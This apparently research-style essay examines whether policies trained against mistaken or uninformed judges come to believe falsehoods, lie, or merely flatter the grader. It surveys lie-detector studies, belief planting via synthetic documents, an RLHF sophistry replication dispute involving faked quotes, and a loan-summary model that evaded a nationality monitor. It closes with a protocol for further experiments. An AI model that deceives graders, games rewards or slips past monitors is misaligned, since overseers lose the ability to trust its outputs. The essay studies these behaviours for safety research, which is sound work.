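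An experiment by Egashira and colleagues comes closer to a false belief about a number. Their grader accepted wrong answers to sums if they were close to the right ones. Models did worse when it accepted only errors that were too high, or only errors that were too low, than when it accepted both, although the one-sided grader initially accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the one-sided grader pushed models to overestimate or underestimate. The sums were always new, so the models couldn't have memorised them. A judge that accepted any oven temperature above the correct one might likewise teach a policy to recommend hotter ovens for pies and biscuits.

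Training on a single false fact can also have effects that these trivia tests would miss. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned a model on many examples asserting one false fact, and repeated this for 12 facts. The more strongly the model still represented the true version, the more often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Teaching a model many new facts can also damage its existing knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that accuracy on facts left out of the training fell by about 15 points, but did not fall when the training contained only facts the model already knew. Both studies trained models to imitate answers, which can change a model more than training on rewards with a strong KL penalty.

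### Why falsehoods about fruit spread

The fruit experiment seems to contradict this, because policies trained only on wrongly graded fruit questions gave false answers on every topic. The passages may explain the difference. Hofstätter and colleagues' policies could contradict a passage on any topic, while trivia questions come with no passage to contradict. This is an inference, since neither study compared the same training with and without passages.

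Other experiments show that models can learn to give wrong answers without a passage. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned models on wrong answers to questions that had no passages, the models also gave wrong answers to new questions on the same subject. These answers were about as absurd as the ones in training. A model that learned the correct answer earlier can follow the rule "give a wrong answer" without a passage to supply the correct one.

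Reinforcement learning can also have broad effects without a passage. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded inaccurate advice about health, law or car maintenance. The model became more likely to give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated prompts. The study measured misalignment rather than factual errors, so it supports the comparison with fruit only indirectly.

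A broader explanation fits all of these results better, namely that falsehoods spread when wrong answers consistently earn more reward and the policy has some way to tell which answers would be wrong. In the runs that used only fruit questions, the flipped labels favoured falsehoods throughout. The hash grader accepted only 35% of wrong answers, so a policy that deliberately answered wrongly would have lost reward. The explanation also fits the mixed fruit runs, where training included other topics on which true answers earned reward, and larger models mostly confined their falsehoods to fruit. A passage may simply make the wrong answer easier to find, especially for a small model.

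The two studies differ in other ways that could matter. The fruit policies had no reward for refusing, and their KL penalty started at a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.2 for the trivia policies. A direct test would be to train the trivia policies on fruit questions without passages, accepting every wrong answer and rejecting every right one. The penalty would stay at 0.2, and "I don't know" would earn no reward. If the policies gave false answers only to the questions they were trained on, that would support the explanation based on passages. If the falsehoods spread to other topics, consistent rewards for being wrong would be the more likely cause.

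What a policy learns from these errors may depend on its size and the kind of task. In two smaller policies, Yue and Vance found that the judges' doubts had much weaker effects on new questions. They also looked for a similar effect in longer answers to everyday requests, but the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on any category, so they didn't train a policy on that task.

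## What these experiments can and cannot show

Suppose a policy trains with a judge that believes cakes bake at 450 °F, and by the end the policy gives that temperature in most of its cake recipes. The reward explains why the false answer became more common, but not what the policy learned. The policy may still believe that 350 °F is right and give 450 °F anyway, or it may now believe that 450 °F is right. It may also have learned a surface rule, such as adding 100 degrees to every oven temperature, or memorised the answers that earned a reward.

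*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model making it believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may say so by reflex, without registering that the statement is false. By this definition, our policy is lying only if it still knows the right temperature.

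### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | Observation that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| The policy memorised answers | It says 450 °F on training questions and 350 °F on new ones |
| It learned a surface rule | It gives wrong temperatures for other foods, on which the judge was right |
| Its belief changed | It uses 450 °F even where nobody grades it, or where the true answer earns more |
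| It knows the truth and says otherwise | It uses 350 °F in its reasoning or in ungraded work, and 450 °F in answers to the judge |

To detect a surface rule, an experimenter needs questions where the rule and the planted belief lead to different answers. Meringues, for example, bake at about 200 °F. A policy that adds 100 degrees to every baking temperature will output 300 °F, while one with a false belief only about cakes will output the correct temperature.

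It is harder to tell a changed belief from a lie, because a policy's behavior can show that it still has the true belief but can't show that it has lost it. A policy that writes oven code for 350 °F still has the true figure, just as Yue and Vance's policies still had the capitals they refused to name. But a policy that gives 450 °F everywhere may have lost the true figure, or may never have been in a situation that brought it out.

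Even a policy that lies may not be trying to deceive anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. They compare a poker player who bluffs with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have a theory about what its owner thinks, or it may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely.

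Smith and colleagues discuss a case much closer to a policy and its judge. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have planned this or acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow.

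An experimenter can test whether the policy adapts its answers to what the grader believes by telling it that today's grader thinks cakes bake at 250 °F. If it adapts, it should switch to 250 °F. If it has only a habit of answering 450 °F, it should keep giving that answer. The policy could also switch because it is simply obeying the prompt, so the experimenter should compare the result with a prompt that attributes the same opinion to somebody who isn't grading.

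### When the policy stays truthful

A policy that still recommends 350 °F after training may be honest, meaning that it told the truth when a falsehood would have earned a higher reward. Or the judge's original knowledge may have leaked into its scores, so that the truth earned a high reward all along.

The judge's recorded verdicts show whether a truthful policy had an incentive to answer falsely. If the judge accepted 350 °F as often as 450 °F, the policy was under no pressure to change, and its truthfulness is not evidence of honesty. If the judge mostly accepted 450 °F, and the policy gave that answer often enough to collect some rewards for it, then the policy passed up reward by staying truthful.

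A policy that doesn't adopt the falsehood could still be held back by inertia, for instance because of a high β. One way to check would be to train another copy with verdicts set by hand to favour a harmless habit, such as giving temperatures in Celsius. The habit should be as common as the falsehood at the start of training and earn the same extra reward, with the same β. If the policy adopts Celsius but not the false 450 °F, it is resisting the falsehood in particular. Nobody seems to have run this comparison.

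### Does the judge have to believe it?

The reward depends only on the judge's verdicts. To claim that the policy deceived the judge in Smith and colleagues' sense, we would also have to show that it aimed to cause a false belief. Our judge already believed the 450 °F figure before the policy wrote anything, so a policy that repeats the figure is agreeing with the judge, which is closer to flattery.

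The clean judge is better for testing this claim because it starts with the true belief. An experimenter could ask it for the right temperature, show it one of the policy's late answers, and then give it a different task that depends on the temperature, such as checking oven code. If it then uses 450 °F, the policy's answer has changed more than the judge's verdict. With the mistaken judge, an experimenter could show at most that the policy's arguments strengthened a belief the judge already held inconsistently, for example by raising the belief rate from 60% to 90%.

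To call the result strategic, the experimenter would also have to show that the policy wrote its answer because of this effect. The judge must really have been persuaded, because if it was only role-playing someone who believes the 450 °F figure, it wasn't deceived.

### Believing and playing a part

Common measures of belief can't distinguish a model that believes a false claim from one that is pretending to. An independent experimenter showed this by telling Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar, which is false. The model scored 100% on all four of the measures that Wang, Griffin and colleagues had used to test SDF. It still scored at or near 100% when the prompt also stated the true fact, or added that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false. A copy trained on 10,000 synthetic documents about honey scored lower, between 48% and 78%.

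When researchers want to know what an ordinary model believes, it is fair to object that a test of belief is meant for models that nobody has told to pretend. The objection is weaker when they are testing ways to plant beliefs, because a model may take a flat statement of something implausible as an invitation to play along. The method would then seem to work even if the model didn't believe the statement.

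The same experimenter tried to distinguish real belief from pretense with a new, harmful claim, that bleach makes a good sports drink. Assistants learn to avoid harming people, so they might stop pretending if it put someone in danger but keep acting on a real belief. The test questions came from imaginary users who planned to drink the bleach undiluted. No version of the model endorsed the bleach often, but the one told to pretend did so most, at 20%, the reverse of what the experimenter had hoped for.

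The training may have been too weak, since it used a quarter as many documents as a standard synthetic document finetuning (SDF) run. A commenter with experience of such experiments suspected that some of the documents contradicted the planted claim, and proposed using facts that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. For example, a model that believes uranium is lighter than air could be asked whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

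Slocum and colleagues' harmful scenarios were better at separating models trained to believe a claim from models pretending to believe it, at least when the claim was plausible. But models don't always stop pretending when a scenario becomes harmful. The independent experimenter found that DeepSeek's R1 kept producing harmful text even after the prompt had labelled the scene as fiction. Harmful scenarios therefore provide useful evidence about whether a model holds a planted belief, but they aren't conclusive on their own.

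Smith and colleagues also looked at how easily a model drops a role, as evidence of whether a prompt had changed its beliefs. When a prompt from the MASK honesty test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent, its answer included stage directions about its ramrod-straight posture. After prompts of this kind, the message "You can stop roleplaying now" nearly always brought back the model's usual identity. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to give up that identity. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have that effect. They conclude that some prompts really change what a model believes, and that plausible prompts may be more likely to do so.

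### The case against planting known beliefs

Smith and colleagues initially hoped that fine-tuning would get around these problems. If researchers could plant a belief in a model and assume the model held it, they would know when the model was contradicting it. The team came to doubt this for three reasons.

Training a model to lie more often changes what it does but may not change what it believes, so the lying could be a reflex. Researchers who plant a belief with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) still have to test whether the model holds it, using the same tests they would use on any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they destroy much of the evidence that the model holds it. They think that whether a belief survives a change of context depends mostly on what the belief is about and little on how the model acquired it. That fits the SDF results, in which planted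 beliefs about Roman concrete held up better than those about cakes.

The objection is weaker against experiments with a mistaken judge than against the lie detectors that Smith and colleagues had in mind. Experimenters can measure the judge's verdicts directly, and those verdicts determine the reward. The true belief that the policy may be contradicting is ordinary knowledge about cakes, which nobody had to plant. But experimenters still have to show that the policy has this knowledge after training, and the objection applies fully to that step.

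An author of *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which treats lies as statements a model believes to be false, replied to the paper's announcement. The author argued that researchers can make progress by looking for such statements and leaving deceptive intent aside, because a model's belief in many factual claims can be measured. Claims about the right temperature for baking a cake seem to be of this kind. Smith and colleagues had considered this approach and thought it helpful but incomplete. A model trained to give a wrong answer after some trigger may believe that the answer is wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Our policy could likewise have learned that 450 °F is correct in questions that look like its training questions.

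Another commenter doubted that "only playing a part" means much for a language model. The commenter argued that a person has one real character underneath any role, while training a model as an assistant may only make one character much more likely than the rest. On this view, safety depends on whether the model would drop the role when the stakes were high, so the harmful scenarios would be informative even if nobody can say what the model really believes.

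### Looking for the belief in the reasoning

Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute accept much of the criticism. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then built 13 of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters.

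The researchers wrote a prompt describing a hidden behaviour, recorded how the model acted under it, had GPT-5.5 tidy the transcripts, and fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt. They threw out any transcript whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. One of the resulting models takes every user to be a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine endings. When asked directly, it reasons that it knows the user's gender but should deny knowing it, and then denies it.

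Since the training included the models' reasoning, they might have been pretending there too. The researchers therefore tried new tasks in which the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. The Qwen 3.5 models acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases, and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78%. A model from earlier research, trained to treat the user as female, had assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. This test resembles Hofstätter and colleagues' work on accepted and revealed beliefs, but with many more cases.

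Cooney and colleagues then tested four lie detectors. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | Lies that a prompt asked for | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the model's activity during its answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe of its activity when asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

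The fourth detector was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The score was partly a result of selection, because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They describe the wider problem as circular. Proving that a model is lying requires detecting the lie in at least one setting, so every proven lie is of a kind that some method can detect.

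The best evidence that a policy trained with a mistaken judge is lying would be reasoning in which it identifies 350 °F as the right temperature, then chooses 450 °F to satisfy the grader. If the reasoning mentions only 450 °F, the policy may be lying or may believe the answer, and a probe that works on prompted lies probably can't show which.

### A reward model that never saw the story

A dispute about a well-known paper shows how easily a judge's ignorance can be mistaken for deception by the policy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's judgements grades the policy. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each of the policy's answers was correct. Training made the policy better at convincing them but no better at the tasks.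 Wen and colleagues called this unintended sophistry and said it arose under a standard training procedure.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this work and reproduced its training curves, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). Their policies had to read a long story, choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for the choice. They then noticed that the policies chose the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers.

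The odd behaviour came from the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens. The team asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still had enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories did not. The reward model saw none of the story and graded the argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself.

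A judge might pass persuasive arguments 80% of the time and dull ones 40%, whichever answer they support (the numbers are invented). A policy trained against this judge gets no extra reward for finding the right answer, but can double its average reward by arguing more persuasively. Training would then make the policy more persuasive and raise its pass rate without changing its accuracy. A policy that knew the right answers and set out to mislead the judge could produce the same pass rates and accuracy.

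But this policy mostly lacked the information it needed to answer the questions. It guessed and then defended the guess, so arguing for a wrong answer didn't contradict anything it believed about the story. It may still have been dishonest in a narrower sense, because Chandna and colleagues describe it as faking quotes and facts to cover the gap, and a model could in principle register that it has made up a quotation.

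A judge with a planted belief rewards one particular falsehood, so a model trained against it should become less accurate on that topic, and its wrong answers should resemble each other. When the judge is ignorant instead, the model's accuracy stays about level and its wrong answers have only good arguments in common.

Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

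Chandna and colleagues also ran the new model and prompts with the story cut short again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story accounts for the gain. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, didn't come back. They write in their summary that the missing text was entirely responsible for that pattern, but this test contradicts that. Changing the model or the prompts was enough to remove it, and they didn't have the computing budget to find out which. They tested only one of the original paper's settings and didn't repeat the study with people.

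The original team replied in a statement that Chandna and colleagues published with the first version of their critique. The team said that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, and that they hadn't prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded the policy to deceive people. They argued that intention is a matter of degree, and that the reward model differed enough from the human evaluators for deception of those evaluators to count as unintended. They said they withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, as in earlier research on debate, and that cutting texts short is common in popular training software.

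The reply makes a fair point that overworked human graders often can't check what they read. Chandna and colleagues answer that judges in the earlier debate research had help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper never mentioned the missing text. The reply also doesn't explain how a policy that hadn't read the story could know it was misleading anyone. The story task therefore shows that training with an uninformed judge can produce persuasive wrong answers, but it doesn't show a policy hiding what it knows. The paper's other task, programming, is less affected. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut off, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result.

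### Wrong answers that become more convincing

A judge can also fail when it has all the information it needs. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems and graded its own answers without a reference solution. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. A hidden check compared each final answer with the known solution.

After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. If a is the policy's accuracy, F the judge's false-positive rate and M the share of right answers it rejects, then

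pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × F − a × M

Because *a* is near 0.2 and *M* is below 0.04, almost the whole gap comes from *F*, which rose from 65% to 91%. The gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*, so this failure must be small when the policy is usually right.

Zhou also used the same frozen judge to grade the policy's wrong answers from early and late in training. The false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% because the answers had changed. With an 8B model, the rate rose from 44% to 93%. An error rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date by the end.

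Other judges cannot replace the gold check. A panel of three models from different developers still passed 55% of the wrong answers from late in training, even though it accepted an answer only if all three agreed. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the known solution instead of the judge's verdict, the gap didn't grow, so the judge's reward caused the growth.

These results do not show that the policy was lying, because it may have had no better answer available without written reasoning. Zhou had suppressed that reasoning to keep accuracy low. With it, a model of this size solved about 84% of similar problems.

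The judge could have done much better, since it solved 93% of the problems when it worked on them itself. Telling it to recompute the answer while it graded left its false-positive rate at 72%. Making it write down its own answer before comparing brought the rate to 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Writing the answer first could also help with planted beliefs, though nobody has tried it. A judge trained with SDF that first had to write "450 °F" might then grade the policy's answer against that figure, instead of rejecting the claim while looking for mistakes.

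### A protocol

No published study appears to have trained a policy on the verdicts of a judge whose false belief came from SDF. An experimenter who wants to run one could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the untrained policy about the planted topic in many wordings. Record what it knows and how often it already gives the false answer.
2. Test the judge in the exact format in which it will grade, on paraphrased questions with true and false answers. Record how often it accepts each, separately for each wording. If it leaks, try making it write its own answer first, or choose a more plausible claim.
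3. Train a clean twin on equally many documents of the same kind that state the truth.
4. Build a control grader with equally many random errors. If the mistaken judge gets 120 of 4,000 verdicts wrong, flip 120 of the twin's verdicts, with the same split between false acceptances and false rejections, but scatter them over all topics. Keep each flip fixed for its question and answer, so that a policy can memorise these errors as easily as the planted ones.
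5. Set up a gold check that neither the policy nor any judge sees, and let it cover other topics as well as the planted one.
6. Train several policies with each grader. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed the inflated pass rate and two did not, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.
7. Freeze the judges and retest them on the policies' late answers. Besides their verdicts, check whether the mistaken judge still holds the planted belief after reading those answers, and whether the clean twin has begun to accept it.
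8. Give the trained policies new questions, other foods, ungraded tasks and a grader with a different opinion, and read their reasoning.

If policies trained with the mistaken judge recommend 450 °F on new questions and policies trained with the other judges don't, the planted belief is the likely cause. If policies trained with randomly wrong grades do equally badly on new questions, bad grading in general is enough to explain the result. If the clean twin also starts to accept 450 °F when it grades answers from late in training, the policy has learned to argue for the falsehood well enough to persuade a judge without the planted belief.
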